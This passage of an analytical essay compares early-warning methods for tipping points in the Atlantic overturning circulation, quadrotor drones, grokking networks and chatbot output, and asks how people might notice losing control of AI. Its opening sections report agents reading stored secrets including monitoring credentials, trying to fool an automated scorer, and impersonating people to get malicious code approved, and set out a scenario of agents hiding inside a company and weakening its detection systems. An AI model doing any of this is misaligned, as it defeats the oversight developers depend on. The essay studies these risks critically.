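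Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks a transition to loss of control is under way, but says that "these are not sharp transitions" (quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*). The article's headline goes further than Russell does in the quoted remarks, where he places the point at which people "no longer have a say in what happens" in the future. He says there is an earlier moment that is harder to notice, when uncontrollable AI is closer than a solution to the problem of controlling it. Most of the people he talks to believe that this moment has already passed.

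Suppose uncontrollable systems are five years away and a way to control them is eight years away. The solution would then arrive three years too late, though nothing visible has changed. It would arrive in time if developers took ten years instead of five, or if researchers found it in four. Passing Russell's hidden moment therefore involves no hysteresis, which strengthens the case for pauses as long as researchers use them to work on control. It is hard to test whether the moment has passed, because nobody knows either date.

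Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He also announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. His change of mind matters because he had been one of the more optimistic experts, but the report gives neither his reasoning nor a probability.

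A gradual process can still lead to irreversible loss, as the Greenland ice sheet shows. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how control of AI might be lost this way. A group of agents could keep itself running secretly inside an AI company, draw in newer and more capable models, and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more of its work to AI. Each step would make the next easier (a self-sustaining feedback) and the group harder to remove (hysteresis). In August 2026, Cotra gave her personal view that agents would probably be able to establish such a hidden group within six months.

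The July attack offers partial support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. But reading credentials is far from disabling the tool, and an alert from OpenAI's monitoring on 19 July led to the clean-up. The agents also tried to fool an automated scorer but made little effort to hide from people. Cotra's scenario requires agents to hide from human investigators for months, which is much harder.

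### What successful containment can't show

Developers have contained the other known incidents of 2026 too. Anthropic and Meta have said their models also broke into real systems during testing. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* describes another test, in which an Anthropic agent invented identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code, with no known harm. These cases show that people can still stop agents that run on a company's own computers, at least once they notice the problem. Companies still own the chips, choose the research goals and check the results.

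A short run of successes is weak evidence even about similar incidents. Suppose developers had contained all five incidents they faced. If the chance of failure were 45 per cent each time, they would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of containing all five. The record could therefore rule out almost certain failure, but not a failure rate of one in three.

The record of past recoveries becomes even less useful as AI systems become more capable. Recovery from one disturbance indicates how a system will handle the next only if the edge of the safe region stays in place, and more capable AI could move that edge. An agent that could copy itself to computers outside the company, or pay for its own computing power, would survive a shutdown like the one that ended the July attack.

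The record also leaves out any agents that nobody has caught, so people could contain every incident they discover even as AI systems become better at avoiding discovery. Staged incidents would reduce this problem, because the organisers would know what there was to find. A developer could have a separate team plant a misbehaving agent in a sealed copy of its systems, then measure how long the usual staff took to find it, remove it and clear away everything it had left behind. Repeating the exercise with each new model would show whether recovery was getting slower, though only for the kinds of misbehaviour the organisers had thought to stage.

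## How well early-warning signals have worked for the climate

Climate scientists have used old temperature records to try to estimate how quickly the AMOC recovers from disturbances. The AMOC should suit early-warning methods better than AI does, because it has a known feedback, a physical theory and more than a century of data. If the methods fail on the AMOC, they are unlikely to do better on AI.

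### From ocean temperatures to a warning

Critical slowing down shows up only in long records, and direct measurements of the AMOC began in 2004, so researchers first choose a substitute index, called a fingerprint. The most common is the sea-surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of circulating water south of Greenland, minus the global average. This region has cooled while almost everywhere else has warmed. Many oceanographers think a weaker AMOC is bringing it less heat, but winds and clouds also affect its temperature. Some researchers subtract twice the global average, or compare the North Atlantic with the South Atlantic, and each version gives a different series.

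Next they remove the long-term trend, because the theory concerns fluctuations around a resting state. Subtracting a straight line may leave slow swings that raise the autocorrelation. A very flexible curve removes the slow swings too, which can hide a real loss of stability.

They then calculate the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in a window, often 50 years long, move the window forward and repeat. A short window gives noisy estimates and a long one blurs any change. For example, if the true autocorrelation of yearly data is 0.5, an estimate from 50 values is typically off by about 0.12, and one from 25 values by about 0.17. The resulting curve also looks smoother than the evidence justifies, because windows that start a year apart share 49 of their 50 years. A 150-year record has room for only three windows that don't overlap.

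Finally, researchers test whether chance could explain a rise by comparing the record with artificial series called surrogates. One method splits the record into waves of different lengths, keeps the size of each wave and randomises its timing. A surrogate made this way has the same overall variance and autocorrelation as the record, but no systematic change over time. If at most 5 per cent of the surrogates show as steep a rise as the record, researchers usually call the rise significant. This test is harder to pass than the shuffling in the study of electric-car adverts.

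### Boers and the first warning

In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2021), Niklas Boers looked for a loss of stability in several indices of the circulation. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, says he used eight independent indices.

Boers also addressed a weakness in the usual statistics. If the weather over the Atlantic becomes more persistent, the autocorrelation of the ocean's temperature rises even if the ocean has lost no stability. He therefore estimated a restoring rate, λ, which measures how strongly the next change in the series depends on its present value, while allowing for persistence in the disturbances. Critical slowing down brings λ closer to zero. At λ = −0.5, half of a displacement disappears by the next measurement, while at λ = −0.1 only a tenth does.

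The observed indices showed a significant loss of stability. Boers repeated the analysis on simulations of the same period from an older generation of climate models and found no consistent sign of this loss. Either the models were too stable, which other evidence also suggests, or something other than the AMOC had caused the observed signal.

### A date for the collapse

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further and estimated a date for the collapse, around the middle of this century if emissions continued on their current path. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* gave the interval as 2025 to 2095.

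The estimate relies on the fold equation, in which the recovery rate k is 2√μ, so k² is 4μ. If the control parameter μ falls at a steady pace, k² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. A researcher can fit that line to past data and extend it to zero. The Ditlevsens used a more efficient method, which finds the version of the fold equation that makes the observed temperatures most probable, but it relies on the same assumptions. In a conference abstract, *Timing the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023), they also reported calculating how the uncertainty depends on window length, a calculation that studies looking only for a rising trend often leave out.

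An invented example shows how sensitive such a date is. Suppose the recovery rate was 2 per year in 1920 and researchers estimate it again in 2020.

| Recovery rate in 2020 | k² in 2020 (4 in 1920) | Year in which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 2063 |
| 1.3 | 1.69 | 2093 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2149 |
| 1.7 | 2.89 | 2280 |
| 1.9 | 3.61 | 2946 |
| 2.0 | 4 | never |

Recovery has slowed in each of the first five rows, which indicates a loss of stability, but the predicted date varies by almost 900 years. An error of 0.2 in the recovery rate moves the date by 30 years near the top of the table and by more than 600 near the bottom.

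The Ditlevsens also had to correct their work. In the archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), they reported two coding errors in the file that produced the estimates, and they supplied new code. The journal published an *Author Correction* (2025) the following August.

### A method that always finds a tipping point

The more serious criticism is that the method can predict a tipping date for a system that cannot tip. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested it on an artificial system that always returns to its resting state at the same rate, although the resting state drifts and the disturbances become more persistent over time. The Ditlevsens' method predicted a tipping date in all 10,000 runs, and extending the trend in autocorrelation gave a date in about three quarters of them.

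Boers's restoring rate did better, but extending its trend still gave a tipping date about half the time. When nothing is changing, random errors make the estimated trend rise in about half of the runs, and any rising line eventually reaches zero. A significance test would have stopped most of these false predictions, because the trends were too weak to distinguish from chance.

The Ditlevsens checked that their equation fitted the temperature data. But in the 2023 preprint of their critique, Ben-Yami's team found that the same equation fitted data from systems with quite different equations about equally well, including one system that could not tip. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the AMOC obeys the fold equation, which generally describes a system accurately only near its threshold.

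Ben-Yami and colleagues questioned other assumptions too. The Ditlevsens' fit implies that the effects of a disturbance to the AMOC fade in about four months, but in complex climate models its strongest fluctuations last between 5 and 100 years. An analyst could easily mistake part of such a fluctuation for a trend towards tipping. In one complex model whose AMOC does collapse, most 150-year stretches of data did not give an accurate date for the collapse. The method also assumes that pressure on the AMOC grows steadily, although air pollution has probably offset part of its weakening in recent decades, and future emissions depend on human decisions.

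Uneven coverage in the temperature records also distorts the variance. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and HadISST, the dataset the Ditlevsens used, fills the gaps with estimates that lean towards the average. This dampens the early fluctuations, so the variance seems to rise as coverage improves. In datasets that leave the gaps empty, better coverage makes the variance fall, because averaging more readings removes more of the random error. Ben-Yami's team compared four datasets and found that the variance rose over the whole period only in HadISST.

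With the same index, the Ditlevsens' method gave tipping dates in the 2000s for the HadISST dataset but in the 3000s for ERSSTv5. With other indices, the dates extended past the year 4700. A third dataset, HadCRUT5, comes in 200 versions that represent its possible errors, and for some indices almost a quarter of the versions gave no date. TerraDaily, a science news site, reported an overall range of 2050 to 8065.

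The Ditlevsens' conference abstract *Fingerprinting the AMOC and predicting a collapse* proposes extracting the signal shared by several fingerprints. That should reduce errors specific to one fingerprint, but not errors they all share because they use the same ship measurements.

Ben-Yami's team, which included Boers, still defended the more modest claim that the system had lost stability. When they allowed for errors in the data, the trend in the restoring rate remained significant, although its steepness varied by 40 per cent in HadCRUT5 and 14 per cent in ERSSTv5. With the same errors, the predicted date ranged from 2050 to infinity. The invented table shows how errors can make the date useless without changing the sign of the trend.

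Even a real loss of stability might not mean the whole AMOC is in danger. The most common index measures temperature in the subpolar gyre, which may have a tipping point of its own. Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter told the Science Media Centre that the instability could lead to something less dramatic than a shutdown, such as a change in where the water sinks.

### Twenty-seven models without the signal

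Climate models could help show whether something other than the AMOC produces the observed signal. Boers and co-workers published such a test on 7 October 2026, in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations*. They examined simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 recent models. None showed critical slowing down in the sea-surface index, although observations of the real ocean do.

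Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2024) reported in a preprint of the study that they took three series from each of 133 model runs: the strength of the circulation at two latitudes, and the sea-surface index. They made 1,000 surrogates of each series and repeated the whole moving-window calculation on them. In 2021 Boers had instead made surrogates of the finished stability curve, which Ben-Yami and colleagues consider a less cautious test.

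The team calculated on a 2026 conference poster that, at the 5 per cent level, chance alone should produce six or seven significant rises in any one statistic among 133 runs. The sea-surface index produced no more than that. The strength of the circulation gave more signals than expected in a few models, but only in some runs. The restoring rate rose significantly in 8 of 30 series from one model and in none of 30 from another. The team therefore recommends analysing many runs of each model, which can't be done for the real ocean because it has only one history.

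Boers and his co-workers still think the real AMOC may be losing stability. They argue that if a process unrelated to the AMOC, such as a change in the winds, could make the index slow down, at least one model should have shown it. None did, and they take this as evidence that the index rarely gives false alarms and that the AMOC is the more likely cause of the observed signal.

The argument depends on at least some models representing any such process well, an assumption the poster states, and on the observed signal not being a product of the measurements. The simulations have complete ocean data for every year, so they can't show how gaps in ship records would affect the index. The team's earlier analysis of data errors addresses that possibility separately.

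The number of runs also limits the conclusion. According to the preprint, all three statistics rise significantly in the observed index, and none of the 133 simulated runs reproduced that combination. If the runs were independent tests, this would put the false-alarm rate below about 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But runs of the same model resemble each other, and if each model counts as only one test, the limit is about 10 per cent.

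The study provides little evidence about missed alarms, because the AMOC does not collapse before 2100 in any of the models. In the preprint, the team wrote that its results could neither confirm nor rule out that critical slowing down can signal an approaching collapse.

### The experts' verdict in June 2026

A few months before that study appeared, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss whether the AMOC could collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application". Their main reasons were that the statistics are not informative enough without a deeper physical understanding of the system, and that false alarms are a serious concern.

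The experts' disagreements illustrate the first reason. They disagreed about whether the cool patch in the North Atlantic is a reliable fingerprint of the AMOC, although the most common index relies on it. They were most divided over whether the circulation has weakened since about 1850. They also disagreed about whether it could tip under realistic warming. If it could not, a statistic that measures the distance to a threshold would mean little.

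The workshop's organisers wrote the report, a preprint, drawing on notes, recordings and a survey of the participants. Their verdict applies to the current methods, and they call for further work on them. The October study may reduce concern about false alarms from physical causes, but it doesn't settle what the index measures or whether the AMOC can tip.

### A jump in the Gulf Stream

If using statistics requires physical understanding, researchers might do better to look for a specific change that the physics predicts. René van Westen and Henk Dijkstra found a candidate in the Gulf Stream, which runs up the American east coast and turns out to sea near Cape Hatteras. According to Live Science's *Early warning indicator hidden within the Gulf Stream could signal the collapse*, the AMOC's deep currents create vortices that push the Gulf Stream south. As the AMOC weakens, so does this push,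 and the Gulf Stream moves north.

Van Westen and Dijkstra slowly added fresh water to a model detailed enough to show these vortices. Over 392 simulated years, the Gulf Stream drifted 133 kilometres north. Then it jumped another 219 kilometres in two years, and the AMOC began to collapse 25 years later.

Such a jump would be much easier to detect than a change in autocorrelation. Satellites already track the Gulf Stream, and detecting a 219-kilometre shift would not require a 50-year window. Satellite data show that the current has moved north over the past three decades. Van Westen interprets this as the gradual first stage, though natural variability may have contributed.

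The finding comes from a single model, and the 25-year lead is unlikely to hold in reality. The simulation added fresh water very slowly and left out global warming. Ben-Yami, who wasn't involved, told Live Science that faster weakening could shrink the lead to "almost nothing". She also said the jump might happen without a later collapse, which would make it a symptom of weakening rather than a warning. Other models could test both possibilities. MacGilchrist and colleagues recommend that such tests raise carbon dioxide instead of adding fresh water, because warming may weaken the circulation differently, by reducing the heat the ocean loses to the air.

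### Missed alarms, false alarms and hindsight

Any warning method can miss a collapse or give a false alarm. Researchers can miss fewer collapses by reacting to weaker signals, but this usually produces more false alarms.

Fast change can cause both errors. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) ran a simple model of the AMOC in which the circulation tipped or survived depending only on how fast the supply of fresh water changed. The variance rose in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. The team's own indicator did better. It measures the error when a simplified model, which includes the changing fresh water, predicts what the system does next. But researchers can use it only if they know which outside condition is driving the change and can measure that condition.

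Warnings can also be shorter when one system's tipping triggers another's. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) modelled a slow system whose collapse pushes a faster one over its threshold. The fast system may look stable and give no warning until the slow one's collapse is under way, even if the original pressure has been building for much longer.

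Many studies test early-warning signals on systems already known to have collapsed, and this hindsight makes the method look better than it is. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found warning signals in a complex climate model, but they had forced the circulation to collapse by adding fresh water. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports that the climate in a region of Africa flickered between wet and dry for more than a thousand years before two ancient wet periods ended. These results show that signals can precede a transition. To find out how often the same signals appear without one, researchers would also have to examine long periods when no transition followed.

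Studying only systems that collapsed can create a false warning signal. Suppose chance disturbances tip a few of a thousand equally stable systems. Those few will often have drifted in one direction for a while before tipping, and a long drift raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. A researcher who collected only their records would find apparent warnings in many of them, although no system had become less stable.

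Ashwin and colleagues warn that researchers can also find accurate signals of past collapses by trying different indices, filters and alarm levels until one works. They recommend naming a period in advance, such as the next 20 years, and testing whether the method predicts tipping within it. In one test, they compared 100 simulated systems that tipped with 100 that did not, and recorded the missed and false alarms at every possible alarm level. They summarise the result as the probability that a randomly chosen system that tipped gives a stronger warning signal than a randomly chosen one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

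The method could perform well when the pressure on a system grew steadily, but it became less reliable when the pressure later eased or when the system was too far from its threshold for the fold equation to apply. Both problems could arise for the AMOC.

### What an alarm is worth

Half of the systems in that comparison tipped. If real collapses are rarer, most alarms may be false even when the method is fairly good.

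Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of systems are approaching a collapse, and that a method detects 80 per cent of those but also raises an alarm for 20 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are approaching a collapse and 40 of them trigger an alarm. Of the other 950, 190 trigger one too. Only 40 of the 230 alarms are therefore correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a collapse from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. In symbols, if p is the probability beforehand, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after an alarm is

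pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Probability beforehand | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 99% | 20% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 80% | 50% | 8% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5.9% |

Detecting almost every collapse makes an alarm only slightly more informative, while cutting false alarms from 20 to 5 per cent makes it much more informative, which is why the experts' worry about false alarms matters so much. Physical knowledge is also valuable, because if other evidence had already put the risk at 20 per cent, the same alarm would raise it to 50 per cent.

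Several alarms are better than one only if their errors are independent. In the first row, a second independent alarm would raise the probability from 17 to 46 per cent. But if both alarms come from indices based on the same faulty temperature record, the second may add almost nothing. Counting how many AMOC indices show a loss of stability therefore exaggerates the evidence unless researchers account for the data those indices share.

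Nobody knows the real detection and false-alarm rates of early-warning signals for an AMOC collapse, because nobody has ever measured such a collapse. Simulations can provide estimates, but these are only as reliable as the models used.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify action. A precaution that costs €1 billion and would prevent a €10 billion loss pays for itself on average if the chance of that loss exceeds 10 per cent. In the first row, the chance is 5 per cent before the alarm and 17 per cent after it, so the precaution is worth its cost only after the alarm.

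## Whether early-warning signals work in AI systems

Researchers can repeatedly trigger abrupt transitions in drones and small neural networks and count how often a warning came first. This lets them measure missed and false alarms, which are unknown for the climate because nobody can make the AMOC collapse repeatedly. Early-warning signals are harder to test in conversations with chatbots, where it is less clear what to measure, and across the AI frontier as a whole, where there is very little data.

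### Drones with damaged propellers

A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers. Its flight controller is a program that reads the sensors and adjusts each propeller's speed to keep the drone steady. A damaged propeller causes vibrations that distort the sensor readings. With enough damage, the controller's corrections make the wobble worse, and the drone may shoot upwards. Engineers call this loss of control, by which they mean unstable flight, not people losing the ability to stop an AI system.

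van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, tested whether critical slowing down precedes this failure. Marten Scheffer also led the 2009 review that made the general case for such signals. The team made 247 flights with 0, 10 or 15 per cent of a propeller blade missing, some hovering and some following a course, in still air and in wind. The drone consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage, and occasionally at 15 per cent in demanding conditions. The researchers calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of each rotor's speed in a moving window.

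Autocorrelation rose with damage, wherever the damage was. A reading from a drone with 10 per cent damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59 per cent of the time, and this rose to 76 per cent at 15 per cent damage. Chance would give 50 per cent. The signal was therefore weak a third of the way to the usual point of failure, and useful but far from certain halfway there. The fold equation predicts a similar pattern, with most of the rise coming close to the threshold.

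The method needed no model of the drone's aerodynamics, and it revealed unintended weaknesses in the drone. Damage to the rear rotors raised autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sat towards the back and made the rear rotors work harder. Damage on the left also had more effect than damage on the right, and one of the left motors ran 5°C warmer than the others.

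van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that the signal can't show how far away failure is or what is causing it. A similar drone with a different controller could still hover with 55 per cent damage. The method also compares the drone with its own normal behaviour, so if the drone was already close to instability when the engineers recorded that baseline, it might fail before the signal changed much. And someone has to choose a variable that reflects stability and measure it often enough.

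A follow-up study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), used the signal to estimate how soon a drone will lose control. It used flight data from four drones, including 91 real losses of control. The first method treated the autocorrelation itself as the probability of failure and raised too many false alarms. The second compared recent readings with two reference distributions, one from normal flights and one for readings near failure. Detectors that look at only the last few readings should react before those that look further back, and the gaps between their alarms indicate how much time is left. The system gave up to 0.9 seconds' notice, which is ample for a flight controller. It doesn't cover collisions or sudden breakages, because the drone doesn't gradually lose stability before them.

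### Three signals of grokking

Grokking, the sudden late switch from memorising examples to solving new ones, is a test case closer to the capability jumps that people worry about. In a typical experiment, researchers teach a network addition that wraps around at 97, so that 50 + 60 gives 13, by training it on perhaps a fifth or a third of the 9,409 possible sums. The network gets all of these right within a few hundred steps, but its score on the rest stays near chance for thousands more before climbing quickly to nearly 100 per cent. The training score does not show that this leap is coming, and the networks are small enough for researchers to repeat the experiment many times.

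Three papers from 2026 each propose a warning signal. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, takes the list of numbers that the network computes for each sum just before it answers, groups these lists by the sum's correct answer, and divides the average squared distance between groups by the average squared spread within them. The ratio rises as the network begins to treat sums with the same answer alike. The method gives a warning when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at training step 3,000.

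Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of training matters. For example, a network might have one adjustable number, currently 0.5, which one batch of examples pulls a tenth of the way towards 0 and another pulls a tenth of the way towards 1. Applying the first batch and then the second gives 0.505, while the reverse order gives 0.495. Xu's measure is this gap of 0.01 divided by the product of the two individual steps, 0.05 × 0.05, which gives 4. If each batch moved the number by the same amount wherever it started, the order would make no difference and the measure would be zero. Xu's method gives a warning when the measure exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

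The third signal comes from Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. It describes how evenly the network's internal representations vary in different directions. The measure is

H = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log d

where d is the number of directions, here 128, and pₖ is the share of the variation in direction k. H is 1 if the variation is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies in one direction. In the experiments H started at about 0.78, equivalent to an even spread over 44 directions, and averaged 0.609 at grokking, equivalent to about 19. The network was concentrating on the few directions it needed for the task.

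| Signal | Task | Runs that grokked | Alarm came first | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between groups | Wrap-around multiplication | 8 | 8 | 950 steps on average, in runs of about 5,100 |
| Order of training | Turning commands into actions | 12 | 11 | 44 to 97% of the run |
| Order of training | Tracking the depth of brackets | 15 | 15 | 17 to 98% of the run |
| Entropy | Wrap-around addition | 10 | 10 | 1,020 steps on average, in runs of about 14,360 |
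| Entropy | Combining reorderings of five objects | 10 | 5 | Not comparable |

These results are better than anything available for the AMOC. In most runs, something measurable changes inside these networks before their test scores rise.

### What the lead times are worth

A long lead time is less useful if its length is unpredictable. In two of Xu's runs with the same learning rate (the size of each training step), the alarm sounded at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

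Xu reports that the lead, which is the time to grokking minus the time of the alarm, follows a power law and grows slightly faster than the time to grokking. Because the lead is calculated from the time to grokking, the two would be related even if the alarm contained no information about timing. If the alarm always sounded at step 1,000, a network that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that grokked at step 20,000 would have a lead of 19,000. The lead would grow nineteenfold while the time to grokking grew tenfold. Xu's formula also needs the time to grokking as an input, which is what a forecaster wants to find out.

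Truong's team does make forecasts. If H* is the entropy at which the network is expected to grok, the remaining number of steps is about

245,000 × (H − H*)^1.65

At H = 0.70 this gives roughly 4,700 steps, but the 95 per cent margin is about 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away. The team's average error of 3.2 per cent applies to forecasts made just before grokking, when little remained to predict.

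Truong and colleagues set the threshold, 0.609, at the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so it also doesn't work as a warning line. Entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs, and a network that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold. The 1,020-step lead comes from a different rule, based on a rapid drop in entropy.

Like the drones, Golwala's signal needs a baseline. When he trained networks on 40 per cent of the sums instead of 30, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and at 50 per cent the two coincided. He suggests that with plenty of data the internal change and grokking happen together. But those networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and his detector takes its baseline at step 3,000, so it could hardly have given a warning. For the same reason, it would miss an ability that appeared early in training.

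### Alarms without a transition

These studies provide the least evidence about false alarms. All eight networks in Golwala's main comparison grokked, so they can't show how often the signal rises in networks that don't grok.

Xu trained six control networks without weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller and encourages grokking. None grokked, and Xu counts this as "no false positives", but the absence of grokking doesn't show that the alarm was never triggered. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the measure grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, well above the alarm's tenfold threshold. The alarm also requires a value above 20, so the growth alone doesn't show how many controls would have triggered it.

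Truong and colleagues found that in a simpler type of network, the entropy collapsed but the network never grokked. They conclude that the collapse is necessary for grokking in their experiments but not sufficient.

### Changing the signal to change the outcome

A signal is more convincing if changing it also changes the transition, and all three studies tested this. When Golwala's alarm went off, he changed the training settings. Raising the learning rate fivefold brought grokking forward from about step 5,600 to step 4,900 on average. In two of three runs, cutting the rate to a tenth prevented grokking within the 20,000 steps allowed. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to about step 16,300.

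These results show that the alarm came early enough to act on. They are weaker evidence that the distance ratio tracks a cause of grokking, since a much lower learning rate slows most kinds of learning. To test the signal, Golwala would have to make the same change at other moments and show that it had less effect.

Xu acted more directly on the measured quantity. Amplifying the order effect roughly halved the time to grokking on the bracket task but made no difference in wrap-around arithmetic. On the command task, mild noise helped and a large push prevented grokking. Xu reports that the noise made grokking 32 per cent faster than in the fastest ordinary run, but the approximate figures, 8,500 steps against 9,500, work out to about 11 per cent. Xu's most consistent result is that suppressing the effect delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, although the suppression also restricts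 the directions in which the network can learn.

Truong's team kept the entropy from collapsing by mixing a tenth of one example's representation into another's. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When the researchers also kept the overall size of the weights on its usual path, the delay was about 8,300 steps, so weight growth probably doesn't explain the delay. But the mixing also blurred the information the network used to answer, which might have slowed learning in another way.

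None of the three signals measures how quickly a network recovers from a disturbance. Truong's team compares its forecasting formula to critical slowing down, but the formula implies that entropy falls faster as grokking approaches. The signals track a reorganisation that is already under way. That can be very useful, but depends on knowing something about the task. Golwala's ratio, for example, requires the right answers to the test questions, so developers could use it to watch for a skill they had thought of and could test, but not for an unexpected one.

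The networks are also tiny. Xu's have between 150,000 and 1.5 million parameters, and all the tasks are artificial. These experiments don't show whether the signals appear in the training of a large language model, which learns many skills at once from mixed data.

### Slow recovery in generated text

Physicists have reported critical slowing down in the text that language models produce, rather than in their training. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly a model favors likely tokens over unlikely ones. If one token is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and only twice as likely at 2. At low temperatures the model tends to repeat itself, and at high ones it writes gibberish.

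In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) examined the change between these two kinds of text. They generated text with a 160-million-parameter model, labelled each word by its part of speech, and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicted another later in the text. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation never died away because the text kept repeating. At 1.6, it faded quickly. Near 1, it shrank in proportion to the distance raised to the power −0.2, so it kept 63 per cent of its strength at ten times the distance.

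Near that temperature, the mix of parts of speech also took longer to settle after the start of a text. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Similar transitions appeared in larger models and other languages. In partly trained models, the effect emerged after about 100 training steps.

The finding shows that a language model can have the property that early-warning methods rely on. But it doesn't provide a warning, because the experimenter sets the temperature and already knows how close it is to the critical value. The most human-like text also came from near the critical point, so a monitor that treated long-lasting correlations as a sign of danger would flag ordinary, well-written text.

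### A formula for when a chatbot turns

Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict when a chatbot's answers will turn from acceptable to harmful. They set out a formula in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) and extended the tests three months later in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026).

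A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Johnson and Huo average the model's vectors for the conversation so far and call the result C. They do the same for six examples of desirable answers, such as "The Earth is round", to get B, and for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat", to get D. Their order parameter is

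x = C · (D − B)

If x is positive, the conversation is more closely aligned with the undesirable answers, and the formula predicts that the model will give one immediately. If x is negative, the model starts with desirable content. Each desirable sentence then pulls C closer to B, which would normally keep the model on course. But if B · D is larger than B · B, which can happen when D is the longer vector, moving towards B strengthens the pull of D even more. The model should then tip after a number of desirable sentences given by

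n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (C − B))

rounded up to a whole number. If B · D is smaller than B · B, desirable answers are stable and the model never tips.

Johnson and Huo illustrate the idea with two-number vectors. If C is (0.4, −0.3), B is (0.8, 0) and D is (0.9, 0.5), then x is 0.21 − 0.32, or −0.11, so the first answer should be desirable. B · B − B · D is 0.64 − 0.72, or −0.08, so this answer won't last. The formula gives (−0.11 / −0.08) × 0.73, or about 1, so the model should tip after one desirable sentence.

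This resembles a tipping point more closely than most proposals for AI do. The model has two competing states, and the undesirable one can sustain itself once the model enters it. The formula can be used to determine which side of the boundary a conversation is on, and it needs only a few extra calculations while the model runs. However, the formula relies on the position of the boundary rather than on any slowing down before it.

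### How much rests on six phrases

The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. The cases came from seven models and three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people. Six of the models had 124 million to 410 million parameters, and the seventh had 12 billion. All are small or old by current standards.

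Johnson and Huo compare their formula's score with a 50 per cent chance of success, but always guessing "immediate" would do better, because tipping was usually immediate. In the February paper, which covers the six smaller models, that guess would have been right in 13 of 18 cases, and the formula was right in 16.

Even that comparison may overstate the formula's accuracy. According to the methods in the February paper, the researchers let the model generate one token and then predict immediate tipping if C · D is at least as large as C · B. They record immediate tipping as having occurred if the same inequality holds after the same token, so such a prediction can't be wrong, whatever the model writes next.

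A better test compares the vectors with the meaning of the text. Johnson and Huo had an AI model, Claude, judge 704 generated sentences, and people who classified the same sentences agreed with it completely. In 16 of 18 cases, the vectors matched these judgments on whether undesirable content appeared. Both failures involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so the two have similar vectors. This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor, because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request often has to name what it is refusing. The judges also counted off-topic and garbled sentences as undesirable, and small models tend to produce such sentences whatever the subject.

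The choice of phrases matters too. When Johnson and Huo recalculated x with random resamples of their six phrases, the range of results included zero for many combinations of model and question, so a different set of phrases might have reversed the prediction. They note that all six models gave the same sign for the questions on the Earth and vaccines. But the models shared the same phrases, so an unlucky choice could have produced the same sign in all six. A second version of their code reproduced the basic inequality with other phrases, though that version came from the same project.

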